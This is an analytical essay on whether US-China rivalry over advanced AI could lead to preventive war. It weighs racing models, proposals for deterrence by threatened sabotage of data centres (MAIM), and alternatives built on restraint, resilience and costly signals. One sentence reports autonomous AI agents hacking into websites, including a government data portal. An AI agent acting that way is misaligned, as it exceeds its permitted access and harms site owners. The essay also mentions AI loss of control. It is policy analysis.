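Historians still dispute how much fear of Russia drove German decisions in 1914. Other powers have declined without a major war. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900, and the Soviet Union did not go to war to save its position in the late 1980s. Both cases fit the worked example, because the American rise took decades and the Soviet Union faced a nuclear-armed rival. But a theory that can explain both war and peace by changing the assumed speed of decline and the expected damage from war is hard to test.

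It is also not always clear which state is declining. Fearon's and Powell's models predict that a rising state will keep the peace while it grows stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Copeland, however, describes Germany as fearing decline because the Soviet Union had more land, people and resources. Officials in Washington and Beijing could disagree in the same way. An American official who counts chips might see China falling behind, while another who counts power stations might see China about to overtake the United States.

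### Why AI might produce a jump

Ordinary economic growth shifts power slowly, as in the steps of 0.05 or more gradually. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why AI might shift it faster. AI systems that help with AI research could produce better systems, which would then help even more, and they could also improve chips and the factories that make them. They think the early stages may already be visible in the work AI agents do for AI engineers. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

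A state that kept such a process to itself for a year could make advances that its rival would need a decade to match. It could also copy its AI systems, and so put far more of them to work than the number of human researchers it could ever train. If the lead let it find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, it would have a decisive strategic advantage. In the worked example, its chance of winning a war would rise from 0.5 to nearly 1, and it would lose much less by fighting.

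Fearon himself doubts that this would happen. In an essay in the same collection as that of Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even brilliant ideas would have to go through procurement and production before they changed the military balance. Rendall and colleagues report that he also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics expect spies to pass the leader's discoveries to the other side before the leader could use them.

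These objections matter less if leaders do not believe them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas spread through American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in 2022: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Together they describe the kind of shift that leads the declining state in the example to attack. Washington, however, then tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips rather than by attacking.

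Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and the tests researchers use to measure it are often imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead, or about to fall behind. Fearon's problem of secrecy would then make the commitment problem worse.

### Whether the laggard or the leader would strike

In most accounts, the lagging state has the motive to attack. It expects to end up at the leader's mercy, and its chance of stopping the leader shrinks as the leader's system improves. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory of war to the years before the first superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of "pre-emptive war", a term it uses loosely to include preventive war, mainly because of the commitment problem.

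The leader may have a stronger motive to attack than the laggard if it expects to lose its lead. In the worked example, a state whose chance of winning is about to fall by 0.3 attacks if the cost of war is below ten times its present chance, minus 1. For a state with an even chance, that limit is 4. For a laggard whose chance is about to fall from 0.3 to zero, it is only 2, since the laggard has little hope of winning even now. For a leader whose chance is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.4, it is 6. This fits Copeland's claim that the dangerous state is the one that is strong but expects to decline.

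An American government that believed China was about to overtake it, through cheaper electricity, a stolen model or a new training method, would have a reason to attack. The leading country might also attack because it expected the lagging one to attack first, which would be pre-emption in the strict sense. The lagging country's preparations for a preventive attack could trigger such a strike.

Both motives depend on seeing the shift in advance. In "Known Unknowns" (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not ordinary growth, so a rival can deter the investment by threatening war if it goes ahead. In their model, peace prevails when both sides can see everything. When a state can hide its programme, a frightened rival may attack on ambiguous evidence, even if the state is not arming. They illustrate this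 with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. AI programmes fall between these cases because the data centres are visible but the models inside them are not.

### Racing to deploy first

Some economists and mathematicians have modelled a different kind of pre-emption. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first circulated in December 2025), pre-empting means deploying AGI before the rival does, and neither side can attack the other. The danger is that a government will release a system before making it safe.

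Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10 and the system has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, the country that deployed it wins a prize worth 60 and the other gets nothing. If it is not, a disaster follows and each country loses 100. The country that deploys first expects 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30. The country that waits while its rival deploys expects −0.5 × 100 = −50. Each country would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

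The expected cost of the disaster, 50, is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. In this example a country will race for any prize above 20, however costly the disaster, but it should expect a gain only from a prize above 120. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the disaster cost each country 1,000 instead of 100, the region would stretch from 20 to 1,020. At the original cost of 100, a planner who cared about both countries equally would want a prize of at least 220 before deploying.

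Tan argues that nuclear deterrence works differently from the AI race. A state that refrains from a first nuclear strike survives as long as its rival also refrains, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. In the AI race, waiting does not protect a state from a rival's mistake.

Concern about safety can make a government more willing to race. Suppose a government thinks its own system has a 0.5 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.4. It gains another 10 from going first, because it believes it is sparing the world a more dangerous system. That gain cancels what it loses by deploying, so it will race for any prize, however small. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several heads of AI companies.

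Tan offers two main remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, but closing the region completely would take a deposit of twice the cost of the global disaster, which he concedes no country or company could post. The other is to promise the loser part of the prize, which in his example would have to be about 45 per cent. Monitoring would calm the race while both countries were far from AGI, but near the end it could show the country that was behind that it was about to lose and prompt it to deploy an unsafe system.

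The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that second place is worth almost nothing, which sceptics of decisive advantage reject. The second is that the rival is about to deploy anyway, so a country's restraint does not reduce the risk. If one country's waiting would lead the other to wait too, the harm from a disaster would no longer cancel out when a country compares deploying with waiting.

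*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, drops the second assumption. In its model, each of two countries chooses either a steady pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets a benefit, *A*, and the other gets a smaller one, *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, *c*. A country that keeps to the steady pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of coming first.

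If (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable, because neither country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so that (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost *c* is 10 and when it is 30.

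| Its own choice | Rival steady, *c* = 10 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 10 | Rival steady, *c* = 30 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60 | 34 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

When the cost is 30, a country has no reason to accelerate while its rival holds back, since doing so would cut its payoff from 60 to 46. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it does better to accelerate too at either cost, because the shared cost cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. The two papers differ on whether the threat of a larger disaster can restrain the race, mainly because Abraham and colleagues allow both countries to hold back, while Tan starts with the race already under way.

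Abraham and colleagues then let the game repeat until AGI arrives. Cooperation becomes easier when the first mover's advantage is small, the shared cost is high, steady development brings better returns in the meantime, and AGI seems far away. With a shared cost of 10 and a one in ten chance of AGI arriving in each round, steady development has to return only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating for cooperation to hold. With a one in two chance, steady development has to return 6 more. Negotiators would therefore do better to start early.

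The countries can also agree to accelerate permanently if either breaks the deal, but this threat works only if each can detect cheating. The study assumes that both governments assess the benefits and risks identically, though it acknowledges that real governments may not. The condition on returns is also hard to meet, since a company that accelerates usually expects to earn more in the meantime.

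### What CNAS wants Washington to prepare for

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to consider the option that these models leave out. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, he recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might act to block a Chinese AGI programme. He also wants the government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. At an online event, he said more specifically that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres.

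Stokes does not recommend an attack, and he warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict. His other proposals include better tracking of the inputs to AGI, tighter limits on American technology that helps China's AI development, and diplomatic channels with allies and Beijing. He thinks the prospects for diplomacy improved after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

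Stokes's caveats weaken the case for a strike. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it will come, and he describes his method as "informed speculation". He argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley and may never do so.

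Stokes divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. He accepts that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. A plan to intervene when China is on the verge of AGI would then have no clear starting point. Power might also shift in small steps, and in the worked example the declining state has no reason to attack when that happens.

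Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence, but conclude instead that the United States should put safety first, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that China has not yet joined. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the more effective a preventive strike is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not building the feared weapon. Better options for destroying Chinese data centres could therefore raise the chance of a mistaken attack unless American intelligence also improved.

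If China learned of American preparations to bomb its data centres, it would have good reason to hide or disperse them, which would make the evidence Stokes wants harder to collect. An exercise might still be useful, because officials could discover before a crisis that an intervention would fail or that they could not keep the war limited.

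## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Stokes wants American officials to work out in private when they might attack a Chinese AI programme. A better-known proposal would have both governments threaten such attacks openly, so that neither tries to dominate the other through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), published that September, replies to the main criticisms.

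### Why a rival would not wait

A rival's superintelligence would threaten a government whether or not the rival could control it. The rival could use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or could lose control of a system capable of endangering every country, including the rival's allies. Promises would not help, because the rival could not credibly commit to keeping them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for instance, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

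They see the greatest danger in "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems carrying out, entirely by themselves, the self-accelerating AI research that Rendall and colleagues describe.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened government to sabotage such a project, and arrange its options as an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, since a government has to know what its rival is building. It might then covertly degrade the rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and later bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

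Threats short of missile strikes, such as cyberattacks and other sabotage, matter because they give the other side time to back down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a "dangerously unstable" situation in which AI projects have become so resistant to such attacks that only missile threats remain.

Several measures are meant to keep deterrence stable. Each government would tell the other which activities would provoke which response, and keep talking as the technology changed. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Neither side would harden its projects so heavily that the other thought it was preparing a bid for dominance. Eventually both would accept inspections, some aided by AI, and checks on where advanced chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version needs no treaty but the more stable versions need verification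 and enforcement.

Under this arrangement, each country would have to leave one of its most valuable industries open to attack. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences is a partial precedent, since it left both countries exposed to retaliation. The strategy's aims are also in tension. Besides deterrence, it calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and for staying competitive, but a country that competes hard may look to its rival as though it is trying to dominate.

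### Which premises carry the weight

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage bids for AI dominance whatever anyone recommends. They also recommend that governments make this situation more stable. Critics have often confused the prediction with the recommendation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney separates the two and reduces the prediction to three claims. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but thinks the same logic would apply if the roles were reversed or if Russia took China's place.

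1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will attack the American AI programme and delay it by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

One researcher puts the chances of the three claims at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives about 25 per cent for the whole prediction. These are his own judgements, but they show how a plausible argument becomes doubtful when it depends on several uncertain claims all being true.

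The 70 per cent figure is a forecast of what Chinese leaders will come to believe, and they do not seem to believe it yet. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. According to Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, an article on international relations theory, China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, but that is a much smaller fear than the loss of great-power status.

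Deterrence also requires AI progress to be neither too fast nor too slow. If American AI improved too quickly, China might notice too late to act. If it improved slowly, China might keep up or steal the models, and would have less reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney's earlier critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions whether either country could gain a decisive lead when their programmes are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage. A small gap today therefore doesn't rule out a decisive lead, but their argument depends on recursion being as powerful as they expect.

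Whether Washington would back down depends on how much risk it would accept. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It borrows an image from Thomas Schelling, the American economist and nuclear strategist, of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely. MAIM's ladder would work in much the same way, since each step up raises the risk of a war that neither government wants.

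Suppose that either country would lose 100 units in a nuclear war, and that China would lose 50 if the United States became dominant. China would accept a risk of war of up to 50 per cent to prevent American dominance. If dominance were worth only 10 more to the United States than continued parity, Washington would accept a risk of no more than about 9 per cent, so it should give way first. But American leaders might believe that China would use a pause to take the lead, and that the United States would lose 50 as a result. They would then accept a risk of up to about 55 per cent, and neither side would have a clear reason to give way.

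The prediction therefore depends heavily on China stopping as well, and on Washington being able to check that it had. Delaney thinks if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI development. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, he expects it would provoke an escalation.

He also notes that Chinese leaders would be less likely to attack if they expected a fierce response. American willingness to back down therefore affects both China's decision to attack and what happens afterwards. If a credible offer of mutual restraint raised both 60 per cent figures to 80, the chance of the whole prediction coming true would rise from 25 to about 45 per cent. Even then, a six-month delay would fall well short of permanently stopping the United States from building superintelligence alone.

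The recommendation also depends on a value judgement. Delaney compares a nuclear war triggered by sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly impossible to make safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear war to ruin the long-term future might not. The first would want data centres left exposed, and the second might want them hardened. Both could support research into verification, which would be useful under either policy.

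### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the balance in which both nuclear powers have a secure second strike, but the two arrangements work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the attack | A nuclear strike | Signs that a rival is nearing AI dominance |
| What the attack is for | Punishing the first strike | Stopping the project before it matures |
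| What each side must know | That an attack has happened | How far the rival's research has got |
| Effect of protecting one's own assets | Makes retaliation more certain, which steadies the balance | Makes sabotage harder, which weakens the threat |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, though strictly speaking it is prevention, and liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM would require both sides to stay ready to strike first.

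Deterrence by threatened sabotage may be less stable in a crisis than nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers hold back because striking first would harm them almost as much as being struck. A threat of sabotage is believable only if striking first would do the saboteur fairly little harm. But a government that expects little harm may also be tempted to sabotage a project that is merely ahead of its own, and then carry on racing.

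Critics have also objected that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and knowledge of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it needs neither, because the prospect of losing a project deters a government whoever the saboteur might be. This is true of the damage, but they also want early acts of sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. An unexplained failure in a data centre would not send that signal, because engineers might take it for a software fault. The saboteur would have to admit what it had done, and its rival would then know whom to punish.

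The Iranian comparison supports the case for deterrence by sabotage less than it seems to. Unlike Iran, China could answer an American attack with nuclear weapons, of which it has hundreds. Having to keep attacking a programme also means that the threat of attack has failed to deter it.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND, called threats of this kind "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. This would be a strong answer if a government could be sure that its rival was making such a bid, but the same data centre might serve hospitals, the armed forces and AI researchers, and its owner could sincerely deny any wish to dominate.

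Proponents also argue that norms change with strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But people accepted nuclear deterrence after seeing what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A government deciding whether to bomb a data centre might have no comparable demonstration to point to.

### Whether anyone would know when to act

The RAND writers object mainly that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each government would watch the other for signs of the critical moment and could easily misread them. The writers warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

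David Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. A state must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing a red line, and its rival must be able both to monitor that line and to communicate it clearly. The rival's ability to respond and its will to do so must both be believable. The threatened harm must exceed the expected gain, and the state being deterred must take both into account when it decides.

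Abecassis thinks MAIM fails most clearly on the red line. Fully automated AI research would be a very late line, and some researchers think recursive self-improvement could move too fast for anyone to respond. Earlier lines are hard to draw because AI models improve at many things at once. A company that trains a better programming model has probably also trained a better AI researcher, whether or not it meant to. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can improve a model a good deal after training it. A country could also approach the line in steps so small that none would justify an attack.

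Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a usable red line, since most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more cautious with its aircraft because a NATO country might shoot one down, even though no one has defined exactly what the aircraft would have to do.

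A threat can work without precise limits, but the examples offered concern actions that a government can easily avoid. Russia can keep its aircraft out of NATO airspace, and no country attacks a power grid in the normal course of running its economy. An AI company, however, moves towards automated research in the ordinary course of improving its products. It could stay well clear of a vague line only by stopping much earlier, which is a far larger concession.

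Suppose that AI systems do half of a country's AI research and that their share rises by 5 percentage points a month. The country would fully automate its AI research in ten months. If foreign intelligence estimates of that share could be off by 15 points, a rival that meant to strike at full automation might do so three months early or three months late. A late strike might still work if fully automated research took a year or more to produce superintelligence. An early strike would hit a country that had not yet reached full automation.

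Better information would reduce the error, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give governments the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, and under MAIM it would need that threat to obtain inspections. It might avoid this problem by threatening something other than the AI project, but that would amount to blackmail, and he thinks it has no precedent.

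Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with espionage and each side's own means of sabotage, and verification to come later. This partly answers the objection, since spies can learn something without anyone's consent. But it also means governments would be making threats when they knew least about each other. Jason Ross Arnold makes a related criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, arguing that the MAIM proposal understates the problem.

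They agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of war, but their strongest argument is that these risks come from the race to superintelligence and would exist with or without MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. The previous section's models of shifting power support them, since states in those models could have reason to attack without any doctrine.

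But this reply covers only the dangers that would exist without a declared policy of sabotage. Such a policy would add prepared attacks, exposed facilities and an expectation on both sides that the other might act at any time. The benefits of talks and inspections might outweigh these added dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja make the stronger claim that their proposals would increase stability whether or not governments cooperate, but they do not establish it, and the proposals that would reduce misjudgement most need cooperation.

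### Whether it rewards sprinting and secrecy

The RAND paper also doubts that the threat would deter anyone. A government that stopped its programme would lose roughly as much as if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage.

Suppose reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 to a government, and its project has a 20 per cent chance of surviving sabotage. If sabotage does no damage beyond the project, the government expects to gain 20 from carrying on and nothing from stopping. If it spent 10 on protecting the project, carrying on would still be worth 10. To make stopping the better choice, the rival would then have to inflict further damage worth more than 12.5 whenever the sabotage succeeded, or cut the project's chance of survival below 10 per cent.

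Mazarr describes how the threat of sabotage could speed up the race. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack, which would give it a veto over its rival's strategy. The less time a project was exposed to attack, the better its chances would be. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly calls the race a sprint and places both countries in the "suicide region" of Tan's model.

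Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined government would have to spend heavily on hardening its projects, leaving less for research. Rivals could steer it away from the riskiest methods by threatening those in particular. If it also refused inspections and talks, everyone would have better evidence of its intentions and more justification for stronger action.

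This is a good answer to the claim that sabotage would achieve nothing, because slowing a rival has value in models of shifting power, where a gradual change is easier to settle peacefully than a sudden jump. It mostly doesn't address a sprint, because a government that believes it can finish before anyone reacts will not spend time on hardening against sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say they do not believe a state would press on against such a response, but they give no evidence for this beyond the size of the threat.

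The strategy's treatment of secrecy has a similar weakness. A government that hides or hardens its data centres might be planning to dominate, but it might also fear sabotage or want to keep its models from terrorists, which is another of the strategy's aims. If rivals treat protection as proof of hostile intent, they will mistake a frightened government for one that plans to dominate.

### When sabotage only delays

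What kind of threat MAIM is depends partly on how much damage an attack could do. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept going at a slower pace. He had not yet seen even unrestricted sabotage, cyberwarfare or missile strikes halt AI development in an exercise, though he admits the sample is small.

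If sabotage would only delay a rival's AI program, the threat may be too weak to outweigh the rival's hope of permanent dominance. The deterrer would then have to threaten targets beyond AI, moving from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis considers far more dangerous. The RAND writers doubt that either country could credibly threaten hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

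Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are vulnerable because they depend on huge data centres that are hard to bury, companies with lax security, and a fragile supply of chips. Protecting them would take significant time and effort, and would make a country much less competitive. If they are right, the threat of sabotage is strongest now and will weaken as governments adapt. This fits their description of MAIM as a way to hold off conflict for some years until states can build something more stable. But a government that relies on sabotage would then have a reason to use it before its rival's defences improve.

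Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, June 2026) uses game theory and reaches a bleaker result. In his simplest model, the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but both choose sabotage, as the teams did in Abecassis's exercises. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. When he adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, those risks could create conditions for cooperation. Similarly, in Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint holds if the shared harm from racing is great enough.

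Two of the RAND critics have since moved towards making AI programmes harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's programmes.

Abecassis would keep the threat of sabotage but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in data centres. Rivals can observe factories and buildings more easily than they can judge how much research a model is doing, and they would have time to correct a mistake. But both countries would give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines once inspections exist. A government would be more likely to accept an early line if it could see its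 rival keeping to it too, so the version of MAIM with the clearest threshold also most needs an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

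## The case for restraint, reassurance and resilience

MAIM depends on both countries leaving their AI projects open to attack. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China protect their projects, promise not to attack each other's, and make their societies harder to cripple. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium", and it is based on a different forecast of how advanced AI will arrive.

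### Many uneven steps

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", over a longer period than some of its advocates predict and at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making may gain less than other fields because they involve so many interacting causes and so much chance. Like Fearon, he doubts that even a real advance would quickly give a country more power, and he expects a delay of years. If he is right, no single moment would let one country dominate the other.

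The forecast bears directly on the commitment problem. In the earlier worked example, a sudden jump led to war and small annual steps did not, but the total time mattered as well as the size of each step. A thousand steps in one year would be nearly as dangerous as a single jump. If war cost the declining state nothing, the rising state could secure peace through concessions only if the whole shift took at least about five years. That minimum would be shorter if war were costlier.

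Mazarr thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen or a model causing harm on its own, and he expected the first within months. Later in 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The timing fits his prediction, but early accidents don't rule out a later jump in AI capability.

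Mazarr's strategy has four elements. The first is restraint and reassurance. Each government would formally promise not to attack the other's AI programme, cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and avoid using new capabilities in ways that looked like subjugation. The second is better intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse. The third is enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He gives most weight to the fourth, resilience, which covers defended and dispersed data centres, stronger cybersecurity, and practice at running essential services in a degraded state. He also wants the United States to be able to retaliate by many means, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

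These elements conflict with each other. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If Beijing did the same, each government would know less about the other and find a promise of restraint harder to check. Two governments that each insist on never falling behind may also race despite their promises. Mazarr accepts that promises cannot settle the matter while trust is so low, and that his forecast could prove wrong if one clear threshold appeared.

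### Riding out an attack

The name of the "AGI Rideout" strategy recalls nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching missiles on warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to keep progressing after an attack, and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They aim to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it, so their plan depends less than Mazarr's on gradual progress.

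Suppose a rival would gain 40 units by halting the American programme and lose 15 through retaliation and the risk of a wider war. If four sites do all the work and saboteurs can disable four, an attack brings a net gain of 25. If the same work is spread evenly over twenty sites, disabling four stops only a fifth of it. The rival then gains about 8 and still loses 15, for a net loss of about 7.

Unlike a promise, this protection works even if Beijing distrusts everything Washington says. But it removes the reward for sabotage without removing the fear that motivates it. A Chinese government that expected American domination would still expect it, and would have fewer ways to stop it short of a larger war. It might also attack before dispersal was finished. Rideout is safest when both countries adopt it and China's nuclear forces remain secure, so that neither country has to stop the other's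 AI programme to survive.

### The fear of being trampled

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses rivals' fear of "trampling", in which the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to threaten another country's survival. Restraint, as they define it, means that Washington would decide against trampling anyone even if it had the power, and would convince rivals of this in advance. They doubt that such an advantage is likely, but a rival that feared one might still start a preventive war.

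Private companies, not the government, are building the most powerful American AI systems. Patell and Guest answer that the government could buy or absorb what the companies make, and that rivals might assume the companies and the government were closely connected even if they weren't. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

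Complete reassurance is very hard to achieve, but a rival may need much less. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States trampled it, and a preventive attack would certainly stop the American programme but bring China an expected loss of 10. If Chinese leaders were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they would attack unless they put the chance that it would then trample China below 10 per cent. If they saw only an even chance that such an advantage was possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it if so, they would wait as long as they put that chance below 40 per cent. The reassurance also needs to last only until China catches up or the balance changes in some other way.

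Washington could try to earn that confidence with costly signals, meaning actions that an insincere government would be unwilling to take. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds. A government can tie its hands by accepting a penalty that falls only if it breaks its word. It can also bear a cost immediately, in instalments, or in a form that it can later recover depending on how it behaves.

Some of these signals fail because domination is so valuable. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to any American government, and that an aggressive one also sees a 30 per cent chance of winning domination worth 100 if nobody interferes. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to reassure China, and an aggressive one as much as 50. The aggressive government would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so China could not use the sacrifice to tell them apart. Tying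 hands avoids this problem, because a restrained government never expects to incur the penalty. But the penalty would have to exceed 100, the value of domination, and few penalties are that large.

Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties. In the "power shift problem", a signal sent today may mean nothing once AI has transformed the balance of power. A $100 billion deposit would deter a government less if AI had since made its economy ten times larger. In the "type shift problem", intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may change their minds as domination comes within reach. Russia promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but seized Crimea twenty years later. The United States agreed to a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 and abandoned it under a new president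 in 2018.

A promise of restraint runs into the same commitment problem it was meant to solve, because the rival has to rely on it only once the promiser is strong enough to ignore it. Public embarrassment would do little to deter a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the United States seemed to benefit, and the wronged country might have no later chance to retaliate.

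### What each measure could prove

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest propose could begin now, without major technical breakthroughs. The table shows how Beijing might see them. A model specification is a developer's document setting out how its AI should behave, and a special access programme is a highly classified project open only to approved people.

| Measure | What a rival could observe | What it could still fear |
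|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic pledges | A public promise that would be awkward to break | A later president who does not care |
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | The published rules and the released model's behaviour | A secret military model with other rules |
| Limits built into hardware | Signed records from the chips | Undeclared chips, or a way round the limits |
| Choice of personnel and rules for internal use | Appointments and published procedures | Dismissals and secret waivers |
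| Special access programmes | Very little | An offensive project behind the secrecy |
| Limits on war powers | Laws and votes in Congress | A president who acts without Congress |

American presidents have found ways around laws, even though laws look firmer than pledges. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end military action after 60 days unless Congress approves it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya beyond that limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". Chinese officials would also know that a surprise attack with a decisive weapon might be over in far less than 60 days.

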